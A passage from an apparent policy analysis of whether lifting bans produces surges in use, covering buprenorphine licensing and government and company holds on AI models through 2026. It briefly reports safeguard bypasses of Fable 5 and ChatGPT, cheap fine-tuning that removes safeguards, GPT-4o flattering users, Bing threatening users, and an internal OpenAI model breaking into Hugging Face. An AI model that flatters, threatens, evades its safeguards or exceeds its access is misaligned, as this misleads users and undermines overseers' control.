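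Smaller studies found similar results. In *Examining Removal of Federal Waiver Restrictions to Prescribing Buprenorphine in Primary Care*, Simon, Hsu and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 56,003 patients at 32 clinics in Washington and Idaho. The number who received buprenorphine rose from 735 in the year before the change to 812 in the year after. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of receiving it were 8% higher, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 20% higher, so a small increase is possible but a large one is not. In *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts*, the number of monthly prescriptions did not jump when the licence ended, and its trend did not change afterwards.

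#### What else held treatment back

Earlier evidence had suggested that the licence was not the main obstacle. Since April 2021, clinicians had been able to skip the training if they treated no more than 30 patients, yet the number of people starting treatment stayed flat from 2019 to 2022. By 2018 an estimated 68,000 prescribers were licensed, but only 42,100 clinicians prescribed the drug in December 2022. These figures measure different things, since a licensed doctor may have had no patient who needed the drug that month, but they suggest that many licensed doctors were not using their licence.

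Simon and colleagues list other obstacles, which abolishing a licence does not remove. Some patients fear stigma or have had bad experiences of treatment. Doctors may feel unprepared, lack time or be reluctant to treat people with addictions, and clinics often have no counsellors.

A programme in Michigan removed some of these obstacles. From 2017 the Michigan Opioid Collaborative offered doctors free consultations and training, expanding gradually across the state's 83 counties. The University of Michigan reports that the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after the programme reached a county, with no such rise in counties still waiting for it. This all happened by 2020, while the licence was still in force. Counties that joined early may have been keener to expand treatment anyway, but the contrast is strong evidence that practical support mattered more than the licence.

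The one year studied may be too short to show the full effect, since medical practice changes slowly. The spread of fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, may also have affected demand for treatment, so the number of people treated might have fallen in 2023 if the licence had remained. In that case, abolishing it did more than the flat totals suggest. Misuse, which the licence was meant to prevent, could not grow much while the number of patients stayed the same. The larger harm was probably that people who could have had treatment still went without it.

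### Why three surged and one did not

The table sets the four episodes against the five conditions for an abrupt release.

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Sports betting | Antibody tests | Buprenorphine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed use built up | Yes, in part | Yes | Hardly | Yes, apparently |
| The rule was the binding constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Workarounds allowed little use | Yes | No | Yes | No |
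| Officials lifted the rule quickly and fully | Yes | State by state | Yes, for seven weeks | Yes |
| Supply could expand quickly | Soviet Union yes, United States less so | Yes | Yes | Drug yes, clinics' time no |
| Use surged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the three surges, the rule was what stopped people from doing something they wanted to do. This was the only condition present in all three but not for buprenorphine. After the licence requirement ended, patients with an opioid addiction still had to find a doctor with the time and willingness to treat them. The repeal therefore made little difference, even though the unmet need was large, the change happened overnight and the number of prescribers rose 27%.

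Sports betting surged after legalisation despite a large illegal market, so workarounds appear to matter less than the five conditions imply. The difference from Prohibition may be the quality of the substitute. Bootleg whisky served drinkers about as well as legal whisky, but in 2018 an illegal bookmaker was a poor substitute for a betting app on a phone. A workaround reduces the later surge only to the extent that it gives people what the legal product would.

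Four cases is a small sample, and each became well known partly because of how it turned out. The reasoning can also become circular, because it is easy to call a rule the binding constraint after use has jumped. The test is useful only if evidence from before the repeal would have given the same answer. For buprenorphine it would have, because the partial loosening of 2021 had no visible effect and the Michigan programme raised use with the licence still in place. For sports betting, the size of the illegal market and the popularity of fantasy sports pointed to strong demand, but not to how fast it would grow.

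The same kind of evidence would be available for a banned AI model. If people in countries without the ban adopt the model quickly, and companies at home pay for awkward substitutes, the ban is probably what limits use, and officials should expect a surge when they lift it. If a partial exemption for some firms produces little use, something else is limiting it, and repeal alone will probably change little.

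## AI systems held back by governments

Governments have held back AI systems and later allowed public access, though seldom after more than a few months. The dates when people got access are well documented, but figures on how many then used the systems are scarce because AI companies rarely publish usage by country.

### Late releases in Europe

GovAI's study of 375 model releases is the broadest record. Of these models, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached Britain later or not at all. That is about 41 and 26 releases, which together roughly equal the study's 68 cases. A model that was late or missing in both markets therefore seems to be counted twice, so fewer than 68 models were probably affected.

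The researchers searched public sources for the most likely reason each model was late and named one primary cause, though they accepted that others might have contributed. Their count of 56 delays caused mainly by regulation therefore depends on what companies choose to reveal. The count could be too high, because a company lobbying against a rule gains by blaming it for a late launch, or too low, because a company with a legal problem may prefer to say that the product wasn't ready.

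Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have had more difficulty than text models. Britain kept broadly the same data protection law as the EU after leaving it, yet had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, uncertainty about the law caused part of the delay, and one clear ruling could allow several products to launch at once.

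The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or Britain late. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before August 2026, when regulators gained the power to enforce the act's provisions on general-purpose models.

GovAI's study measured release dates, not use, so Markeviciute (2026) goes further than the study in reporting that the rules are "stalling AI adoption" (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The study gives an obscure research model the same weight as ChatGPT, and its 68 cases combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived. Only the late arrivals could have produced a surge, and the study does not follow them after release.

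A delayed launch might not cause a surge if people get a good alternative first. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus web app, the best-known late arrival, launched in the EU on 14 May 2024, after the 71-day wait. One day earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, a strong competitor that it offered even to non-paying users.

### Meta's assistant in the EU

Meta delayed or withheld more of its models than any other company in GovAI's study, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. The product most Europeans would have noticed was Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in the summer of 2024. That June, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta's data practices for the whole EU asked the company to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta put off the launch, saying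 the assistant would be second-rate without local data.

Meta began launching its AI assistant in Europe in March 2025, with a version that could only chat in text. Europeans had waited about 18 months longer than Americans, but only the last nine months can be attributed to regulation, because Meta had not planned to launch in Europe before mid-2024.

Meta reported about 700 million monthly users of the assistant worldwide in January 2025 and 1 billion in May. The assistant launched in Europe between those dates, but use was also growing elsewhere. Meta did not give a separate figure for Europe, so outsiders cannot tell whether Europeans caught up with other users, or how fast.

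Availability, at least, changed abruptly, because Meta added the assistant to apps that hundreds of millions of Europeans already had on their phones. Meta made the decision for all its users, much as a national telephone company can convert a whole country's network within a year. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused its market position by adding the assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it. Monthly user counts for an assistant introduced this way also include people who tapped the new button once and never used it again.

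### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The best measurements of what happens when access returns come from Italy. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI disabled the service for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns. ChatGPT was four months old when the block began, so the people who lost access had only recently started using it.

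Two research teams used the block to estimate how much ChatGPT helped programmers. Both compared Italian users of GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, with users in nearby countries that had no block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. The fall was in the share of users listing an employer or other organisation who published a finished version of a program on a given day. That share averaged 2.4%, and the block lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, nor did any measure among users who listed no organisation.

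The same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users instead of about 8,000. They found that the block had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these programmers down.

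Both papers cover only the first days of the block, so neither can show what happened when it ended. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They measured productivity by new projects, code changes and proposed changes to other people's projects, and knowledge sharing by reviews, problem reports and discussions.

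| Italian activity compared with before the block | During the block | Four weeks after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | −6.4% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Knowledge sharing | −2.8% (not significant) | +9.6% |
| Programming languages new to the user | −8.4% (weak evidence) | +1.3% (not significant) |

Over the four weeks of the block, Italian programmers lost about a quarter of one normal week's output (4 × 6.4%). To make it up within the next four weeks, they would have had to produce 6.4% more than normal. The estimate for those weeks ranges from roughly 6% below normal to 4.5% above, so they very probably went back to their ordinary pace without making up all the lost work.

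The increase in knowledge sharing is the one sign of overshoot. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that programmers spent some of the time ChatGPT saved them on reviewing other people's work. The estimated increases in the four weeks after the block were 3%, 6%, 21% and 11%, and only the third was statistically significant by itself. If people had been clearing a backlog, they would have been busiest in the first week. Users with moderate experience accounted for most of the rise, and Bonabi and colleagues do not explain why these users shared more than they had before the block, when they also had ChatGPT.

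The two teams reached different results for beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that the productivity of the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2% during the block and stayed 8.5% below normal afterwards, though the evidence for the second figure is weak. The difference might be due to timing, if beginners benefit from four days without a distracting tool but do worse when they lose its tutoring for four weeks. However, the studies also define experience and output differently.

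#### Ways round the block

Italians began looking for workarounds almost at once. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italy's search index rose by about 52 points more than expected on a 100-point scale, then fell back over the next three days. Use of harder-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% that week. These figures don't measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

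People in Italy could also still legally use Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes programmers' code, both of which ran on OpenAI's technology. To see whether programmers had switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. A smaller drop in the first group is what one would expect if some programmers had switched, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

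Italy's output caught up with that of France and Portugal straight away and did not overshoot. Little else could have happened after a four-week block. Users already had accounts and knew how to use the product, and some had never stopped using it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the block, so it had no dramatically better model to offer when the block ended. Output is also an indirect measure of use, since neither team could see how often Italians opened ChatGPT.

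### China's first approvals

China delayed the public release of chatbots instead of interrupting their use. Since 15 August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Baidu, the country's largest search company, presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March but limited it to invited testers while it waited for approval. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, and several rivals, including Zhipu, Baichuan and SenseTime, opened theirs at about the same time.

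Most of the conditions for an abrupt release were present here. Baidu had improved its model during the five and a half months, millions of people had read about ChatGPT, which was officially unavailable in China, and the government approved several companies at once. Baidu reported that ERNIE Bot answered 33.4 million questions in its first 24 hours. The app topped Apple's chart of free apps in China.

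That is the number of questions, not users. If each user asked ten, about 3.3 million people tried the product on the first day, or 0.3% of China's internet users. Baidu counted 45 million users by mid-October and 100 million by the end of December, four months after the opening. ChatGPT, which no approval rule had delayed, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Baidu's total grew more slowly even though it includes everyone who had ever signed up, not only monthly users.

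By that comparison, approval led to a fast launch but no larger a surge than a popular chatbot can achieve anyway. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT was available in many countries and had no established competitor in its first months. Several approved Chinese services also split the demand, so one company's figures understate the total.

Later Chinese figures suggest that product quality mattered more than the date of approval. The state body that counts the country's internet users estimated that 249 million people used generative AI in December 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. The number more than doubled in those six months, almost two years after the first approvals and just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that competed with the best American ones. China also kept its approval rule throughout. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024,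 most of them during that year, so the products reached the public steadily.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American episode of June 2026 involved far stronger models, and the ban began and ended suddenly. On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners that used it to defend software against attack.

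On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring two of its models to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order therefore also applied to internal deployment, which most AI laws don't regulate. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

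The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

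Testing before release did not prevent the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total and found no method that defeated them across the board. The company had warned at launch that narrower methods probably existed.

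#### How the order ended

During the suspension, Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It stopped the technique in more than 99% of attempts but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

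Few laws end as completely or as quickly as these controls did. Congress had not voted on them, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed them and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Officials can withdraw a rule they imposed by letter with another letter, before any group has formed that benefits from keeping it. AI Impacts' reasons for expecting bans to fade slowly apply much less to orders like this one than to legislation.

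Customers could not be sure that the order would stay lifted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". A firm that expects another order has a reason not to rebuild its work around the model, just as clinics had a reason not to rebuild theirs around telehealth while Congress kept renewing their payments for a few months at a time.

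Anthropic also rationed the model when it came back. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay for it separately. The company extended that date more than once, and from 20 July it included the model permanently in its more expensive plans, still limited to half of the allowance (Willison 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*). Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, attributes the original plan to a shortage of computing power and the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The shortage therefore held back any surge in use during the first weeks.

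#### Use after the return

No public data track daily use of Fable 5 before, during and after the order. The available figures are monthly and come from companies that process other firms' payments or requests.

Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many companies' AI models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows that in June, when Fable 5, the strongest public model, was unavailable for more than half the month, the volume of text passing through the gateway grew 29% and spending grew 27%. Removing the model did not visibly reduce total use. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* adds that Anthropic took over 60% of spending on the gateway in every month from December 2025 to July 2026, when its share was 65.1%. Most of Anthropic's customers evidently kept working with its other models.

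Some customers may have switched to open-weight models, but they probably account for little of the rise in those models' share of the gateway's volume, from 11% in April to 29% in June. The order took effect only on 12 June, and open-weight models made up under 4% of spending. These customers had also chosen the most expensive model on the market, whereas open-weight models are the cheapest.

In July, the month Fable 5 returned, business customers of the payment company Ramp spent 28.0% of their Anthropic model budget on Opus 4.8 and 8.3% on Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, according to Ramp's figures. Fable 5 came third. Willison thinks this supports the idea that Fable 5's price put customers off. Since each request to Fable 5 cost more, its share of requests must have been even lower than its share of spending.

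These figures show no surge, but there could have been a short one. A rush in the first week of July would not be visible in a monthly total, and Anthropic's limits would have restrained it. The figures also leave out the individual subscribers who were probably keenest to get the model back. The public had had access to Fable 5 for only three days before the order, so use had almost no earlier level to return to.

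There is less evidence on misuse. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a general method for unlocking Fable 5's dangerous abilities, and that US government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Nobody has published a comparison of the model's misuse before and after the suspension. The order may have prevented some attacks in those 19 days, but if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, attackers could have used those instead.

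### GPT-5.6 and access before release

While Fable 5 was off the market, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed GPT-5.6 would go first to a few government-vetted organisations. OpenAI released the model to the public in July, and by 12 July Willison had described its strongest version as clearly in the same class as Fable 5. The restriction therefore lasted about two weeks at most.

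OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, then rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion. Press coverage credited the launch of GPT-5.6 after a slow start to the year. This is the largest jump after a delay in this section, but the delay can explain little of it. A much better model would have raised revenue whenever it came out, and holding the public launch back from late June moved the rise into the third quarter, making that quarter's growth look bigger. Most likely, a short delay postponed growth that would have happened anyway. Separating catch-up from the effect of an ordinary launch would require OpenAI's daily figures.

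The rules under which the government gets early access to new models were supposed to be voluntary. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the June executive order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and then to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that even before the order, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had itself chosen to restrict that model.

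After the June episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to any model that greatly advances abilities relevant to national security. It also promised access to the model's safeguards, and staff and computing power for testing. If other developers do the same, most objections should come up before a model is released, and officials would seldom need to recall one. Reviews of at most 30 days would also keep unreleased models from accumulating, provided that officials finish on time.

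#### Demand that disappears

Dean Ball, a critic of the government's approach, argues that even a short delay causes a permanent loss. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), he calls the supposedly voluntary programme a licensing system that developers cannot refuse. In a passage Willison quotes, Ball says a model earns back its cost mainly in the few months after release, while it is still among the best. Competitors then catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay cuts into that period.

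If that is right, part of a delayed model's value is lost during the wait and cannot add to a later surge. Fable 5, for example, came out on 9 June and had a public rival of its class by 12 July at the latest. It could therefore have been the only public model of its class for at most 33 days, and the order took up 19 of them, more than half. Anthropic then released another model, Opus 5, on 24 July.

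However, the argument depends on the delay hitting one developer while the others go on releasing. If every company waits 30 days before each release, rival models are also 30 days late, and each model stays ahead for about as long as before. In June the government delayed both companies in turn, and restricting GPT-5.6 gave Anthropic back some of the time it had lost to the export order. Moreover, Ball describes a loss to the developer. A customer who uses a rival's equally good model has lost little and has no reason to rush back when the first one returns.

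### What short delays reveal about long ones

Models can improve much more during a ban of several years than during any of these short delays. The table shows how far the best models would advance during each delay if their capability doubled every six months, the rate assumed earlier to illustrate waiting periods for AI research. The five-year ban is hypothetical.

| Delay | Length | Growth in the best models' capability |
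|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 19 days | 7% |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 28 days | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU | 71 days | 31% |
| ERNIE Bot in China | 168 days | 89% |
| Meta AI in the EU, from the Irish request | about 9 months | 190% |
| Five-year ban | 5 years | about 1,000-fold |

The rate is invented, but any plausible rate gives a similar contrast. Even if capability doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in five years and by less than 4% in 19 days. An improvement of a few per cent cannot cause a visible jump in use, so the lack of a jump after the Fable 5 order is almost no evidence of what would happen at the end of a five-year ban. The Meta delay was long enough to be informative, but it is the one delay without separate figures on use.

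Long bans also affect users differently from short ones. Italian programmers and Fable 5's customers kept their accounts, habits and software and expected the service to return within weeks. After a five-year ban, most potential users would never have tried the product, and they would have to go through the slow early stages of adoption described by the Bass curve. The longer ban would let far more capability build up but leave people less ready to use it, and these episodes cannot show which effect would be stronger.

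These cases are more useful as evidence about workarounds. Italians were searching for VPNs on the first working day of the ban, and Anthropic's business customers seem to have kept using its older models. If people find substitutes that quickly, a ban on one product will mostly shift use to others, leaving less unmet demand when it ends. A ban covering every strong model, which no democratic government has yet tried, would be harder to escape, though open-weight models already downloaded would still run.

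The companies already have figures that would settle some of these questions. Meta knows how many Europeans used its assistant each week after March 2025, and Anthropic knows how many requests Fable 5 handled on 11 June and on 2 July. Regulators could ask for daily usage figures by country as a condition of lifting a restriction. They would have measurements from the many short delays before they had to decide how to end a long one.

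## AI models that companies held back or released in stages

AI companies sometimes delay their own models without a government order, for reasons similar to those regulators give. Some of their public reports describe what they did with the time.

### GPT-2 and the idea of gradual release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, and released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce spam, false news and impersonations, so it released them in order of size over the next nine months. The table lists each version's size in parameters, or weights, and includes OpenAI's next model for comparison.

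| Date | Model | Parameters | Size compared with the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | GPT-2 | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August 2019 | GPT-2 | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November 2019 | GPT-2, largest version | 1,558 million | 2.0 times |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, by application only | 175,000 million | 112 times |

Between stages, OpenAI watched how people used the released versions and shared the larger ones with outside researchers. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the last one. The plan did not change, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it. OpenAI had also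 built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

The final step was therefore small and apparently harmless, but this may not have been because of the staging. GPT-2 may never have been as dangerous as OpenAI feared. Two graduate students from Brown University had also published their own copy of the largest version in August 2019, and by November other organisations had released bigger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

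GPT-3 was a much larger step than all the GPT-2 stages together. OpenAI ran it on its own servers and admitted users from a waiting list until November 2021, so it could monitor their use and cut them off. It could do neither with GPT-2, whose weights it had published, so each stage of that release was irreversible.

By 2023 OpenAI had made gradual release a general policy as it worked toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would give people and governments time to understand the technology and adjust to it, and would give OpenAI practice in running such systems. It also named dangers that could make it change course, including helping malicious users, disrupting the economy and "accelerating an unsafe race".

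In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one sudden moment and described it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and each release also helps to "give society time to adapt". The company now described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier wording that called the caution disproportionate to the model's apparent power.

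Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage regards the GPT-2 release as an early example of the gradual approach, because OpenAI released the model in steps and published what it learned at each one. The dispute affects later decisions because if a precaution counts as a mistake whenever no disaster follows, a company will need strong proof of danger before it delays a release. Such proof is rarely available in advance.

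The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, found OpenAI's new position confusing. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), it asked what a "continuous" process was supposed to mean. A continuous process can be fast or slow. If capability doubles every six months, the public gets a fourfold improvement in a year whether it arrives in one release or twelve. Frequent releases make each step smaller, which helps people who need to see a new ability before they can respond to it, but not an institution that cannot absorb a fourfold improvement in a year.

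### Faults that tests miss

OpenAI also argues that a company learns things from real use that it cannot learn beforehand. The best-known example is an embarrassing one, the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praising bad ideas and encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

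OpenAI had tested the update, but none of its tests measured flattery. It had also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This small staged release was misleading because people tend to rate a flatterer highly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The fault became impossible to ignore only after the update reached a service with hundreds of millions of users.

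The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives older examples of problems that appeared after release. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and tried to seduce others, and people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing. Changes made after testing can also make the results unreliable. A little extra training can remove a model's safeguards, for as little as $200 in one experiment, and connecting a model to new tools can give it abilities that the tested version lacked. The think tank wants governments to intervene before companies develop the most dangerous systems, partly because a model that stays inside a company can still be stolen or escape by accident. It does not conclude that companies should release models to find their faults.

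More recent evidence suggests that a company can find many faults before it releases a model to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on one problem for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole tasks instead of single actions, and then let a limited group use the model again.

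OpenAI presents this as support for gradual release. It supports releasing a model to a few closely monitored users, which is a weaker claim than saying the public should have it early. Internal use also carries risks. For example, one of OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face.

Early public release can also push competitors to hurry. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and within ten weeks Google had announced a rival and Microsoft had launched the Bing chatbot. Microsoft had been working on its chatbot for longer than that, but ChatGPT's success probably hastened the launch. If so, OpenAI's release, which was partly meant to help it learn, contributed to some of Bing's faults. A company that releases in small steps benefits from the feedback, but any harm from a faster race affects everyone.

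### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected others, perhaps including attackers, to have models with similar abilities before long. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before others had similar models.

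*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared this with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, since both companies publicised a model by stressing its dangers. OpenAI's partners studied what GPT-2 might do, but Glasswing's had the more definite job of repairing flaws, which they could count.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The security company Palo Alto Networks released an update with more than five times its usual number of fixes. The head start improved readiness at such companies because they own their code and pay people to maintain it.

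Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

### The ledger of flaws

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, with a ledger that tracks each one. The first column gives the number of candidate flaws, most of which nobody has checked.

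| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Repaired, by Anthropic's count | Marked fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's reviewer, Patrick Garrity, concluded that the project was overwhelming the people it had promised to help. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that Anthropic added 11,813 candidates between September and November while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

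Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's page and found that the review understates the repairs. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have since published a repair, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 are those whose status in the ledger has changed. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

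Even by the larger count, most reported flaws were still unrepaired. In May, maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to the page as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November they had repaired 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The pace was about 21 a week over the summer and about 26 a week in the autumn. At the autumn pace, repairing the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years, and Anthropic would be reporting new ones throughout.

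Many of the reports do not need a repair, so the queue is less alarming but wastes more effort. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything (Anthropic, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 whose status VulnCheck could see, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine were still awaiting assessment. Outside firms checked 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real, but this share includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to repair.

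The ledger listed two repeat reports in September and about 1,670 in November. In many of these cases someone else had found the same flaw first, so the head start was shrinking while the reports waited to be processed. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubts that the head start was large to begin with. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge it. If he is right, attackers could have done as well with models already on sale. However, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Both judgements may be correct, because finding flaws and carrying out an attack are different skills.

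VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws that it traces to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the figure would be the same if defenders had used their head start to repair the flaws before anyone exploited them.

### How large the step was for Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model of the same class, on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the release followed the company's statement that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had repeated that statement as late as 22 May, 18 days before the release.

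Anthropic cannot have timed the release of Fable 5 to the completion of the repairs. By convention, whoever finds a security flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, so that maintainers can repair it and users can update. Even a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day of Glasswing would still have been within that period when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic released the model when its own engineers had the safeguards ready, although the repairs depended on thousands of other people who were far from finished.

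The public got a large improvement in most abilities but, by design, almost none in hacking. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the new model led a broad index of AI performance and tests of programming, office work and scientific research. The chatbot passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Amazon's researchers showed within three days that this barrier was imperfect, which led to the government's June order. The barrier still let Anthropic release most of what the model could do without waiting for the slowest fixes.

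Anthropic has since widened access to the hacking skills, depending on the kind of user. In June it announced access for about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In October it merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*. Wider access adds to the defenders' workload, because every new organisation finds more flaws that somebody has to repair.

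### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

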